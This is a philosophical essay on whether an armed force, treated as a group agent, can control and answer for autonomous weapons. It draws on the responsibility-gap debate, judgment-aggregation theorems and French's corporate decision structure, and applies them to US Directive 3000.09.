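# Can an Armed Force, as a Group Agent, Control Autonomous Weapons?

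## The question and the ideas it rests on

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. For about twenty years philosophers, lawyers and diplomats have argued over whether people can keep control of such weapons, and over who is responsible for the harm the weapons do. Most of them have looked for an individual, such as a programmer, an operator or a commander. Some philosophers of collective action hold that a well-organised collective can also be an agent, with aims and responsibilities that are not simply those of its members. On this view, an armed force (a state's whole military organisation) is another candidate, since it is among the most organised collectives.

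Suppose a commander orders a drone to search a district and attack legitimate targets, without requiring anyone to confirm each strike. The drone finds a column of enemy soldiers who have put down their weapons and are signalling that they want to surrender. Its software classifies them as a legitimate target, and it bombs them. The law of war forbids attacks on soldiers who have clearly surrendered, so a pilot who did this knowingly would face trial. In this case, though, neither the commander nor the programmers chose to attack the column, and the programmers didn't know it existed.

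The case comes from Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), in which the machine knows that the soldiers want to surrender and kills them anyway, perhaps to avoid the burden of guarding prisoners. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich later retold the story with the misidentification, which is an important change to the case.

### In, on and out of the loop

States have never agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. The one above is close to those the US Department of Defense, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch have used, as Oimann (2023) points out in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Writers on the subject usually sort weapons by the human's position relative to a "loop" of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing.

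With a human in the loop, as with remotely piloted drones, the machine gathers and processes data but a person selects the target and controls the attack. With a human on the loop, the machine can run through the whole sequence while a person supervises and can step in. The standard example is Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the attack. Until a few years ago, most specialists thought no such weapon existed for use against people in a changing environment. Then a UN panel of experts on Libya reported in 2021 that the Kargu-2, a drone that circles over an area and uses machine learning to pick out objects, may have hunted down retreating soldiers with no data link to its operator. By November 2026, according to activists in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), armed drones that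 can strike on their own had been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely.

The amount of human control over a weapon, and so its place among the three positions, depends on the procedures of the organisation that owns it as well as on its engineering. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret, can detect and target a person three kilometres away and could in theory fire by itself. Its maker has said that every customer requires an operator to enter a password before it can fire. If one customer dropped the password, the same gun would have a different place among the three positions.

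Some people would widen the loop to include all of those procedures. A US Defense Science Board task force wrote in 2012 that there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous sailors, airmen or marines, because people still set the goals, decide on deployment and write the rules. This is partly right, but a loop that wide includes nearly every weapon ever built, and it no longer distinguishes a pilot who looks at a target from an officer who released a drone six hours earlier.

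Oimann traces the alarm to four features combined, not to autonomy alone: the machine makes the decision to attack (many unarmed systems navigate by themselves without causing alarm), it searches for targets instead of waiting for them, it aims at people, and it relies on machine learning, so its designers have not written out the rules it applies. The drone in the surrender case has all four features, whereas Iron Dome attacks rockets and only in defence.

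### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and many diplomats want states to guarantee "meaningful human control", meaning that people must keep enough control over the use of force to direct it and answer for it. Supporters of this standard disagree about how much control is enough. Some think a person must approve each target. Others would accept a commander who limits the area, the time and the type of target and then lets the weapon operate. Philosophers use the phrase slightly differently, to ask what relation between a person and a machine would make it fair to blame the person for what the machine does.

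Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, told the UN Security Council that no weapon or method of war should take the fighting beyond the limits of human control, in a statement published on 24 November (ICRC, 2026). The Geneva talks have not turned that demand into law. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons, after Russia had refused the word "negotiate". A group of government experts will report back in 2028. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. Until the group reports, anyone judging a particular force will have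 no agreed international standard of control to apply, only the existing law of war and any rules the force has set itself.

Sparrow gave reasons in 2007 to doubt that putting a person back in the loop would be a lasting remedy. Combat is getting faster, in places faster than a human being can decide. The radio link between operator and weapon is a weak point that the enemy will attack early. Once one state fields weapons that work without the link, its rivals have a strong incentive to follow. Even while a human veto lasts, it does not settle everything. A fighter pilot may fire only at what a computer has marked as hostile, and if the computer was wrong, the pilot acted on a judgement that there was no time to check.

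### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name in 2004, writing about learning machines in general. Responsibility for machines used to divide fairly neatly between maker and user. The maker was at fault if a machine departed from its specification, and the user was at fault if the machine worked to specification but was put to a bad use. A machine that learns upsets this division because its behaviour comes to depend on data it picks up in use, so neither the maker nor the user can predict it. Blaming either of them for what they could neither foresee nor control seems unfair.

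Sparrow applied the argument to war and strengthened it. He holds that a just war requires someone whom others can hold morally and legally responsible for every killing, above all for the killing of civilians. For Sparrow, killing people when nobody can answer for the decision treats them like vermin and leaves their families with nobody who can give them a reason. The condition also matters in practice, because the rule that soldiers must distinguish legitimate from illegitimate targets has no force unless some identifiable person can break it. A weapon fails the condition only if, by its nature, it typically makes it impossible to find anyone responsible, so accidents do not count against it.

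Sparrow then considers who might be responsible, starting with the programmers. They are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, whoever sends it out accepts that risk. Besides, a weapon that learns will make choices its programmers neither predicted nor controlled, and blaming the programmers for these would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

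The commanding officer seems a more promising candidate for responsibility, since officers already answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks the comparison fails because an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, makes choices, which its orders influence but don't determine. The more it chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish the officer. Sparrow also finds it hard to take seriously the idea of holding the machine responsible. That would require being able to punish it, and real punishment requires that the machine can suffer, in such a way that people would owe it recompense if it turned out to be innocent. No weapon comes close to meeting that condition.

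Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not really control them and too immature to bear the blame themselves. Using autonomous weapons would therefore be unfair either to the victims, if nobody answers for their deaths, or to the officer who answers for a decision the machine made.

The strength of this argument depends heavily on what "chooses" means. Sparrow concedes that if a weapon's autonomy amounts only to unpredictability, the comparison with artillery may be close enough, and the officer stays responsible. The drone in *Killer Robots*, which considers the burden of keeping prisoners, is meant to be more than unpredictable. The weapons that armed forces can buy are much closer to Himmelreich's version, where the drone misclassifies what its camera picks up. For those weapons, the argument has to rely on Matthias's premise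 about prediction, and prediction comes in degrees. A commander who uses a drone knowing from trials that it mistakes surrendering soldiers for fighting ones one time in fifty has accepted a known risk, much as a gunner does. A commander who has no error rate because the software changed last week is less able to foresee the harm, though one might well reply that the wrong lay in flying the drone in that state.

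List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, adapts a definition of a responsibility gap from Himmelreich. There is a gap when an agent other than a human being does some harm, a person who had done the same thing would be responsible for it, and nobody is in fact fully responsible. A careful pilot who could not have seen a white flag through smoke would not be to blame, so a drone that fails in the same smoke leaves no gap. An engineer who deliberately programs a weapon to hit civilians leaves no gap either, because the engineer is responsible.

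Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines the gap more loosely, as a mismatch between the responsibility that the leading theories can attribute to people and the amount that somebody ought to bear according to robust intuitions. This definition usefully leaves open whether the theories miss someone who is responsible or people simply want someone to blame. The three-part definition is better for judging a force because it gives specific things to look for in a given strike.

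The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that nobody will be answerable for some deaths, but deny that this is a special problem. Oimann reports their comparison with a bridge, which engineers build to an agreed tolerance. If it collapses under conditions it was built to withstand, somebody did bad work, but if a once-in-a-century storm brings it down, perhaps nobody did. Autonomous weapons could have a tolerance too. But then somebody has to decide how many wrongly bombed columns are tolerable, test the weapon against that figure and withdraw it when it does worse, and in an armed force no one person does all of this.

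### From the individual to the force

Much of what an armed force does already has this character, even without autonomous weapons. Merel Ekelhof followed the decisions behind a conventional air strike, in which an F-16 attacks a military base with satellite-guided bombs. As Oimann describes the study, other staff plan the mission and validate the target before take-off. The pilot flies within range of the target, enters the coordinates and presses the switch at a moment that the aircraft's computer suggests. The pilot who releases the bombs is therefore not one of the people who decide to attack the base.

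Ethicists call this the problem of many hands: so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them can fairly be held responsible for it. Oimann argues that this differs from a responsibility gap, since there is still a responsible agent, namely the group. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, goes further and argues that the supposed gap around new AI systems is just a problem of many hands and collective agency. That would help in the case of the surrendering soldiers, because people have long experience of holding organisations to account. But it works only if an organisation can bear responsibility, and philosophers disagree about whether it can. Some say that groups are not agents at all, others that they are minimal agents, and others, including List, that a group can be a responsible moral agent if it meets certain conditions.

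Any account of what makes an armed force more than its people would rest largely on its documents and procedures, which mostly stay in place as officers come and go. Doctrine is its published, standing guidance on how it fights, which might advise against releasing a searching drone over a town. Rules of engagement are orders that state when, where and against whom its members may use force, and they usually change from one operation to the next. An ordinary order tells a particular subordinate to do a particular thing, such as patrol a district until dawn. The chain of command is the line of authority that carries orders down and reports up, so that each person has a superior who is responsible for the orders they receive. Command procedures are the fixed steps by which staff prepare, review, approve, pass on and change all of these.

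That persistence is one reason to think of a force as a group agent, an organised collective that acts on representations and goals of its own. A crowd is not a group agent. List's example is the pedestrians who happen to be on a street at one moment, since treating them as a single agent explains nothing about what they do. Joint action lies in between. Workers on strike, or villagers who together provide a public good, share an end and coordinate, but the agents are still the individual workers and villagers. Soldiers who push a lorry out of the mud also act jointly, and once the lorry moves, no group with a goal of its own remains. An armed force carries on with a campaign plan after every officer who drafted it has retired. It can also do so while its generals quarrel about the plan. In List's view, disagreement among members does not count against group agency, so long as one cannot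 explain what the whole does without treating it as an agent.

Whether a given force controls its autonomous weapons then comes down to four questions.

1. Does the force have beliefs and aims of its own, so that it represents its situation, pursues goals and acts on both?
2. Whose acts count as acts of the force, and not merely as things that somebody in its uniform did?
3. Can the force recognise reasons, moral ones included, and act differently because of them?
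4. Does the weapon follow the force's reasons, in a way that leads back to at least one person who understood the weapon and their own part in using it?

A yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the next. A force can have clear aims, yet the drone that bombed the column may have belonged to a militia it had only supplied, or been launched by an officer against orders. The strike can be the force's own, approved at every level, yet the force may file every report of dead prisoners without ever changing a rule. Or it may take those reports seriously, rewrite its rules of engagement within the week and train every commander in them, while the drone's software still has no category for surrendering soldiers.

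## First test: does the armed force have beliefs and aims of its own?

The word "agent" suggests an inner life, and hardly anybody thinks an armed force has one. The test asks for less than that. List uses a definition from *Group Agency*, a 2011 book written with the philosopher Philip Pettit, on which an intentional agent is anything that meets three conditions:

- It has representational states, which are its beliefs about how things are.
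- It has motivational states, which are its goals, or how it would like things to be.
- It can act on its surroundings on the basis of these states, pursuing its goals in line with its beliefs.

List's example of an agent is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it. Animals and robots can meet the conditions for agency too. A moral agent must also be able to answer for what it does.

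An armed force has a candidate for each condition. Its representational states are its intelligence picture, the maps, databases and assessments its staff work from. Its motivational states are the objectives in its campaign plan, such as reopening a road by the end of the month. It acts when units carry out orders. The three also have to connect. If analysts conclude that a bridge is down, and planners reroute a convoy the same afternoon because they still want the road open, the assessment plays the role that belief plays for the tea drinker. If the assessment goes into a database that no planner opens, the force has stored the information but does not believe it.

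List, in *Group knowledge and group rationality*, holds that a group can have beliefs only if some structure, formal or informal, lets it endorse a judgement as its own. A sergeant's hunch is therefore not a belief of the force. Armies have many such structures. For example, once someone signs an assessment, the other sections treat it as settled until a person with the authority to withdraw it does so. Stated objectives need more suspicion. A plan may put the protection of civilians first while every battalion gets its fuel according to how much ground it takes, and the fuel allocation is then better evidence of the force's goal than the plan.

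It is less clear that an armed force has aims of its own, because governments decide which wars it fights. In *The Justice of Punitive Wars*, Koons (2026) draws on List and Pettit to argue that punishment can be a just cause for war because groups, like individuals, can be responsible for what they do. If the group that goes to war is the state, perhaps the army is only its instrument. But the three conditions do not depend on where a goal came from, and a lawyer who takes a case acquires the aim of winning it. An armed force likewise turns a political aim into objectives that its own planners choose, and it usually has some aims that no minister gave it, such as saving a favourite aircraft from budget cuts.

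The group being tested can also extend beyond the armed force. *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?* (Taylor, 2021) applies the idea of group agency to the military-industrial complex, which includes arms makers. Anyone applying the test should therefore first specify whether the group is a task force, a service or the whole military organisation, because the result may differ between them.

This test is easy to pass. The drone that bombed the surrendering column arguably passes it too, since it represents objects as targets, has a goal that people gave it, and acts on both. List would not object to this, and suggests thinking of group agents as a kind of artificial intelligence whose hardware is social instead of electronic.

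### Do we need the force to explain anything?

A sceptic will say that talk of an army's beliefs and aims is only a figure of speech. "The army intends to take the town" may just be a quick way of reporting what a few generals intend. It can also be unclear which group a speaker means. When Mark Esper was US defense secretary, he told CNN that "we" were not looking to start a war with Iran but were "prepared to finish one". As an article from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, points out, he could have meant the military or the American people.

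List answers with an argument from explanation:

Premise 1: We cannot make sense of how certain organised collectives behave without treating them as intentional agents.

The second premise is that if we cannot explain an entity's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we are provisionally justified in thinking that it really has that property.

Conclusion: We have a provisional justification for thinking that these collectives really are intentional agents.

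Premise 2 takes a principle that people already accept in physics and applies it to groups. Nobody has seen gravity apart from its effects, but we believe in it because we can't explain falling and orbiting without it. The premise includes the word "provisional" because our best theories may change, or because there may be some special reason to distrust them in a given field. An economist could well offer such a reason by saying that the profit-maximising firm is a convenient fiction that happens to predict prices.

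Premise 1 is partly an empirical claim about the social sciences. List's evidence is that economists apply the standard rational-actor model to firms, and that scholars of international relations apply it to states, for instance when they model the Cold War as a two-player game. The case for armies is less clear. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, explained the same events in three ways: as choices by governments that behave like single rational persons, as the output of large organisations following routines, and as the result of bargaining among officials. Soviet crews laid out their missile sites in Cuba much as they did at home, which helped American analysts recognise them. This was normal for crews working from a manual, but it would have been a stupid choice for a single agent that wanted to hide its missiles.

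This doesn't refute premise 1, because without the Soviet aim it is hard to see why there were missiles in Cuba at all. But it suggests that a force can act as one agent when it decides to ship the missiles and as a set of routines when it installs them. So it is more useful to ask whether a force is an agent with respect to particular decisions, here those about when to release autonomous weapons and on what terms.

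Intelligence officers try to predict what an opposing army will do by working out what it wants and believes. Their success is a rough check on whether the army has beliefs and aims of its own. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that anything we can usefully predict in this way is an agent. List treats successful prediction only as good evidence of agency, and requires the thing to meet the three conditions as well. The difference matters for armies, since a force can look like a single agent to its enemy simply because one gifted general runs it.

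### A targeting board that contradicts itself

Even if the force does form judgements, many people contribute to them, and the results may not be consistent. For example, suppose a targeting board of three officers approves a strike if and only if (P) the object is a military objective and (Q) the expected civilian harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage. All three officers accept that rule, and they vote as follows.

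| | P: military objective? | Q: harm not excessive? | Strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officer B | Yes | No | No |
| Officer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board's judgments are inconsistent even though each officer's are consistent. By majority, the board holds that the object is a military objective and that the harm is not excessive. Under its own rule it should therefore strike, but a majority also holds that it should not.

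The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this pattern in courts with several judges, where it is called the doctrinal paradox. Pettit and others saw that it isn't specific to law, and the general version is called the discursive dilemma. Rewording the rule doesn't remove the pattern. *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, an essay on the dilemma, describes a court that must order a retrial if there was inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge finds only inadmissible evidence, another finds only a forced confession, and a third finds neither, so most of the judges want a retrial while most reject each ground for it. Our board would be in the same position if its rule were to call off any strike that would hit a non-military object or cause excessive harm.

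If the board follows its majorities on each requirement, it can even approve a strike that every officer opposes. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe a similar case in which workers decide, on the basis of three requirements, whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Suppose the board also has a third requirement (R), that the planners have taken all feasible precautions, and each officer doubts a different requirement. Then P, Q and R each win by two votes to one, but all three officers vote against the strike.

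### The impossibility theorem

It is tempting to blame majority voting, but List and Pettit proved in 2002 that a very large family of procedures has the same trouble. The version here follows List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*. Suppose that the board must judge at least P, Q and "P and Q", along with their negations. We want a rule that turns the officers' judgements into judgements of the board and meets four conditions:

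- Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of judgements the officers might hold, so long as each officer's own judgements are complete and consistent.
- Collective rationality: the board's judgements are also complete, so that it takes a view on everything before it, and consistent.
- Anonymity: every officer's judgements have equal weight.
- Systematicity: the board's judgement on a proposition depends only on the officers' judgements on that same proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

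No rule meets all four. Take a board of three officers. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of yes votes matters, and that a given number has the same effect for every proposition. If one officer votes for the strike, two vote for "no strike", and the board has to accept exactly one of the two. So either two votes are enough for acceptance and one is not, or one vote is enough and two are not. With the votes in the table, the first rule makes the board accept P and Q but reject the strike. The second rule, which is implausible but possible, makes it reject P and Q but approve the strike. Either way, the board contradicts itself. The same argument applies to any larger board with an odd number of members, and a board with an even number fails whenever its vote splits evenly.

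List and Pettit think this supports the case for group agents. If a board gives its members equal weight and always reaches a consistent view on every question before it, it can't settle each question by applying the same voting rule to its members' votes on that question. It must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject, and in that sense its views are its own.

Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, object that the conditions neither describe how groups make judgements nor set a standard for how they should. They are surely right that the conditions don't describe how armed forces make judgements, since no headquarters gives a lieutenant's reading of the law the same weight as the legal adviser's. The theorem therefore can't show by itself that an army has views of its own. It is still useful, because a force that dependably reaches consistent judgements on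 everything before it must fail to meet at least one of the other three conditions, and we can learn a good deal about where its judgements come from by finding out which one.

### Ways out

Most workable procedures give up systematicity and treat some propositions as more basic than others. With a premise-based procedure, the board votes on P and on Q and derives the rest, so it approves the strike. With a conclusion-based procedure, it votes only on the strike and refuses it. That is consistent, but the board has no view about why it refused, so it can't tell a planner whether to come back with a smaller bomb or a different target.

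A sequential procedure takes the propositions in a fixed order and follows the majority on each, unless earlier judgements already settle the question. If the order is P, Q, strike, the board approves the strike. If the order is P, strike, Q, the board accepts P, refuses the strike, and then has to record that the civilian harm would be excessive, which only Officer B believes. Whoever writes the agenda can therefore decide the outcome. Members can also manipulate it by misreporting their views. Under the premise-based procedure, Officer B, who opposes the strike because of the harm, can stop it by pretending to doubt that the object is military, but this leaves a false entry in the intelligence picture for the next board to rely on.

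List describes another version, the distributed premise-based procedure, in which people each judge only the premises they specialise in. This is much closer to a real headquarters, where the intelligence section settles what the object is, another section estimates the civilian harm, and the decision follows from the two. The procedure gives up anonymity along with systematicity. It can also produce odd results. Of the six ways to give P to one of our officers and Q to another, three lead to a strike. In one of these, B settles P and C settles Q. The strike then goes ahead because of the judgments of two officers who would both have voted against it, while A, the only one in favour, has no say.

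Accuracy is the reason to put up with this. Suppose that an ordinary officer judges each question correctly eight times out of ten, and that errors are independent. One officer deciding alone gets both questions right 64 per cent of the time. Three officers voting on each question get both right about 80 per cent of the time. Two specialists, each deciding one question and right nine times out of ten, get both right 81 per cent of the time with one person fewer. B's doubts about civilian harm may also deserve little attention if B is an expert on radar sites.

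An autonomous weapon acts as another specialist in this procedure. Before launch, the staff settle Q for a whole district and a whole night. In the air, the drone settles P for each object in turn and attacks without anybody putting the two answers together. If the force's procedures treat the drone's output as settled for the purpose of attacking, then the drone's classification of the surrendering column seems to have been a belief of the force, even though no person in the force held it.

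Groups can give up other conditions instead. If discussion aligns the officers' doubts, so that anyone who doubts P also doubts Q, majority voting gives consistent answers and the board adopts the views of the officer in the middle. This gives up universal domain, because the procedure works only when the officers' views line up in this way. Or the board can give up completeness and accept only what more than two thirds of its members accept. With three officers this requires unanimity, so our board would have no view on P, on Q or on the strike. It would then hold fire by default, which is sensible for a planned attack but unworkable for a unit under bombardment.

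### The commander decides

A soldier would probably object that armies don't vote; the board advises and the commander decides. List reports a theorem by Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees that strengthens this objection. If we drop anonymity and keep the other three conditions, the only rules left are dictatorships, in which the group's judgements are always those of one particular member. If an army stays consistent in this way, its "group mind" is one officer's mind.

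Wood (2024), replying to a later article by Isaac Taylor, makes the related point that in almost all cases one or more people will be plainly responsible for the decision to deploy autonomous weapons. This can be true even when a group agent deploys them, since a group agent can act only through people. The soldier goes further, objecting that the beliefs and aims are the commander's too.

One reply is that commanders rely on premises that other people have settled. A general who approves forty strikes in a night has not studied the imagery for each one. For each strike, the general receives a line stating that the object is a military objective and a figure for the expected civilian harm. The soldier can answer that believing your experts still means believing something yourself. This answer seems to me too strong to dismiss for a commander who reads and weighs each file.

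The objection is weaker where the commander never forms a view on P or Q and just signs what follows from them, because the staff's procedure then supplies both the premises and the inference. The record of overrides is evidence of whether the objection holds. If the commander overrules the staff whenever the two disagree, it does. If overruling is rare and requires written reasons, the arrangement is closer to one List and Pettit find in companies, where the directors have authority to keep the company from contradicting itself and the shareholders can revolt.

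Commanders also rotate, often after a year or two, and the force's aims outlast them. Rotation alone proves little, since a monarchy outlasts its kings but its beliefs and aims may change with each one. It is evidence that the force has aims of its own when policy stays the same as the officers change. If strikes in a district double in the week a new general arrives, and neither the enemy's behaviour nor the rules have changed, the aims were the general's rather than the force's.

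Standing policy can also constrain a force's decisions. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises in January to cut taxes, promises in June to spend more on defence, and must decide in September whether to cut everything else. Armed forces can face the same problem. Suppose a headquarters promises its allies in January that it will not strike within 500 metres of a hospital, and in June orders its units to stop all rocket fire from a certain district. In September a launcher appears beside the district's hospital. The commander, who may have made neither commitment, must find a decision that fits both or get one of them changed. But a policy constrains commanders in this way only if they can't quietly waive it. Rules of engagement do so when a higher headquarters sets them and checks that people follow them, but guidance that the local commander wrote and can rewrite at will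 does not.

So the objection succeeds against some forces, such as a militia in which one leader picks targets by phone and everyone else carries out the orders. The objection mostly fails against a large professional force with separate intelligence, legal and operations staffs. Many forces fall in between, and one that normally works through its staff may resemble the militia in a crisis, when the chief takes personal charge.

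### Roles without a super-agent

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig thinks we can describe everything an army does without treating it as a group agent. Ludwig (2025), in *Responsibility Magnets and Shelters in Institutional Action*, starts from sentences like "They moved the bench". When people move a bench together, each contributes to the same movement of the bench, and there is no further agent who moves it. When they intend to move it together, each intends to contribute under a shared plan.

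Institutions add what Ludwig calls status roles, which are positions that work only because people accept that a certain person holds them. In the same way, a bottle cap can serve as a pawn in chess if both players agree that it is one. A private's role is to follow orders from higher ranks, while a captain gives orders to lieutenants and takes them from majors. When people leave these roles, others replace them, so an army can last for centuries without needing, in Ludwig's view, a "super-agent" to hold it together. A conscript who has lost all interest in the war remains a private as long as everyone else treats him as one. Acceptance can also come from outside the institution. A review of Ludwig's 2017 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes this point about the US Supreme Court, and it applies equally to an army, whose ranks mean something partly because ministers, courts and taxpayers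 recognise them.

On Ludwig's account, a campaign plan outlives the officers who drafted it because new people take over their roles and the plan that comes with them, so its survival is not evidence that the armed force is an agent distinct from its members.

List agrees that what the members do, under the organisation's structure, determines what the group does, but denies that the group's attitudes can be reduced to theirs. The board with three requirements shows why. If we know how each officer judged P, Q and R, and which procedure the board uses, we can work out what the board concludes without assuming anything further. Yet "the board favours the strike" can't mean "most of the officers favour it" or "the senior officer favours it", because no officer does. The board's judgements as a whole depend on the officers' judgements as a whole, but its judgement on one question can't always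 be worked out from theirs on that question alone.

Ludwig could reply that the officers have only accepted a procedure and agreed to act on its output, and that calling the output a belief adds nothing. The conference abstract *Institutions, Generic Agency, and the Agent-Exclusion Problem* (2020) quotes Ludwig's remark that institutions "obviously do not constitute in any ordinary sense a thinking being". The philosopher Michael Bratman agrees, but has suggested that institutions might have a more generic kind of agency. The abstract compares this to the agency of a wasp, which digs a burrow for the purpose of laying her eggs, though biologists who say so don't mean that she deliberated.

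List's three conditions are not much more demanding than that. A well-run force has beliefs and aims if this is all they amount to, but not if they require a thinker. Someone judging a particular force can apply the test without settling that question, because either way the evidence is who holds which role, what the people in those roles pass to one another, and whether decisions follow. Ludwig's own classification of roles helps here. It separates the people who establish facts, those who decide, those who carry out decisions, and those who oversee the rest, and it requires the overseers to be independent of whatever they oversee.

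The disagreement has larger consequences for blame. Ludwig assigns blame to individuals according to their roles, while Seumas Miller assigns it to individuals jointly. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Beyond the Band of Brothers*, the just-war theorist Jeff McMahan rejects Michael Walzer's picture of soldiers as instruments of the state and holds that they act in war as individuals with full moral agency. None of these views rules out that the force has aims in List's thin sense.

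### Signs of failure

An agent can be wrong, and can sometimes contradict itself, as people do. A contradiction counts against a force being an agent only if nothing in the force's procedures reveals it.

Contradictory orders from different headquarters are the clearest reason to doubt that an armed force is a single agent. Suppose an air headquarters releases drones over a district with a target profile that covers any group of armed men moving at night. In the same week, a ground headquarters arms a village police force there and sends it out on night patrol. Each headquarters has consistent beliefs and a sensible aim. Pilots who saw the patrol might have radioed to ask who it was, but the drones only apply the profile, which the patrol fits. How serious the conflict is depends on whether some body has authority over both headquarters, sees both orders, and can act before nightfall. If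 no such body exists, the evaluator is probably dealing with two agents and should test each separately.

A group can also fail to combine what its members know. List mentions the US intelligence services, which failed to draw certain inferences from information they already had before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many people attribute that failure to how the services were organised. Similarly, an armed force's procurement branch may have a trial report showing that an autonomous weapon's software mistakes surrendering soldiers for fighting ones, while the operations branch plans to use the weapon against a retreating army. It may be nobody's job to put these facts together and conclude that the weapon shouldn't fly.

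A policy that doesn't affect decisions is harder to spot. Many forces have written policies on human judgement over the use of force, but the wording alone is not evidence of their aims. An evaluator should ask for a strike that the policy stopped, a launch that it delayed or a weapon that it took out of service. If a year's records contain no such case, and staff paste the policy's wording into the approval form after the commander has decided, then following the policy is not one of the force's aims. The force may still be an agent, but one whose aim is to get strikes approved quickly.

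## Second test: whose acts count as acts of the force?

Even when an armed force has aims of its own, not everything its people do counts as an act of the force. Suppose an air force releases a drone over a valley to search for and attack armoured vehicles, while a bored sergeant at another base launches the same model at a farmer's tractor. Most people would say that the air force attacked the vehicles and the sergeant attacked the tractor, even if they also blame the air force for leaving drones within the sergeant's reach. Both cases involve the same hardware and uniforms, so the difference must lie in how the organisation works.

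### French's decision structure

The American philosopher Peter French explained the difference for corporations in a 1979 article, *The Corporation as a Moral Person*, and in the book *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984). He had also edited a 1972 volume of essays on the My Lai massacre, in which American troops killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers.

On French's account, every company has a corporate internal decision structure, or CID structure, made up of a chart and some recognition rules. The chart sets out the posts in the company, who reports to whom, and whose approval each kind of decision needs. The recognition rules let people tell a decision of the company from one that somebody in the company happened to make. French took the idea of recognition rules from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who used it for the rules by which officials tell what counts as law.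 Some recognition rules concern procedure, such as a vote at one level and ratification at the next. Others concern policy and require the decision to carry out, or at least fit, the company's established aims and beliefs.

In French's example, three Gulf Oil executives decide whether to join a uranium cartel. They read reports from the departments below them and vote to join. Their private motives may have nothing to do with the company's, and one may only want a promotion. The decision is still Gulf Oil's, because the executives voted in their official roles, by the set procedure, and in line with the company's policy.

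French relies on Donald Davidson's point that one event can have several descriptions and be intentional under only some of them. Hamlet means to stab whoever is behind the curtain and doesn't mean to stab Polonius, but there is only one stabbing. In the same way, an executive's vote can also be the company's decision to join a cartel, so French doesn't need a separate event in which the company decides. The CID structure entitles us to redescribe the vote as the company's decision.

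The US policy on autonomous weapons shows how one person's act can count as the act of a group. In January 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, approved the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. When she signed it, the department replaced its 2012 policy. An engineer who signed the same document would not have changed the policy. The directive also stayed in force after Hicks left office in 2025, which suggests that it was not only her opinion.

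The policy rules are the weak point because they make it easy for an organisation to disown its members' acts. If a general signs a procedurally valid order to bomb a hospital, the force can reply that bombing hospitals is against its policy, so the act was the general's alone. Whether that reply is valid should depend on the policy the force actually follows. If the general signs such an order every month and is then promoted, bombing hospitals is the force's policy, even if its manual forbids it.

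In the 1984 book, French separates aggregates from conglomerates. An aggregate is just the people in it, like List's pedestrians on a street. It becomes a different aggregate when its membership changes, and any blame it bears divides among its members with nothing left over. A conglomerate survives changes of membership. It has procedures for reaching decisions, stricter standards for its members than those that apply to the public, and defined roles that give members power over one another. Armed forces fit this description very well; a soldier, for example, can go to prison for not turning up to work. But soldiers can also form an aggregate, such as forty who get drunk and burn down a bar. French's account would not make the fire an act of the army.

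### One weapon, from legal review to launch

Applying this account to a real force requires finding its organizational chart and its rules. The United States publishes more of these than most countries, so the example here is an imaginary American drone that circles over an area for an hour, searches for armoured vehicles with a camera and software, and dives on the ones it finds without human approval.

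Directive 3000.09 is the main document. Breaking Defense, a trade news site, reported that the 2023 revision grew from 15 pages to 24, with a full-page flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a new working group on autonomous weapons. In an official account by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, an official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No new text seems to have appeared by early December, so what follows uses the 2023 version. Anyone judging the US force should first check for a later one.

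The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, although many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* reports that the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in Pentagon policy, and Lawfare explains that the directive only determines which weapons need extra scrutiny before development. The directive is a good example for French's purposes because it consists largely of rules about whose approval counts.

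The process starts with a legal review, in which lawyers for the service that wants the drone consider whether it is unlawful by nature, for instance because nobody can aim it at a specific military target. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to review new weapons. The United States never ratified the protocol but has reviewed weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. The lawyers' opinion counts as the force's because department policy gives the job to their office and requires the review both before formal development and before fielding. If the project manager gets a favourable email from a friend in another legal office, the force has not reviewed the drone. A review of last year's software also doesn't count as a review of a drone that now flies with this year's.

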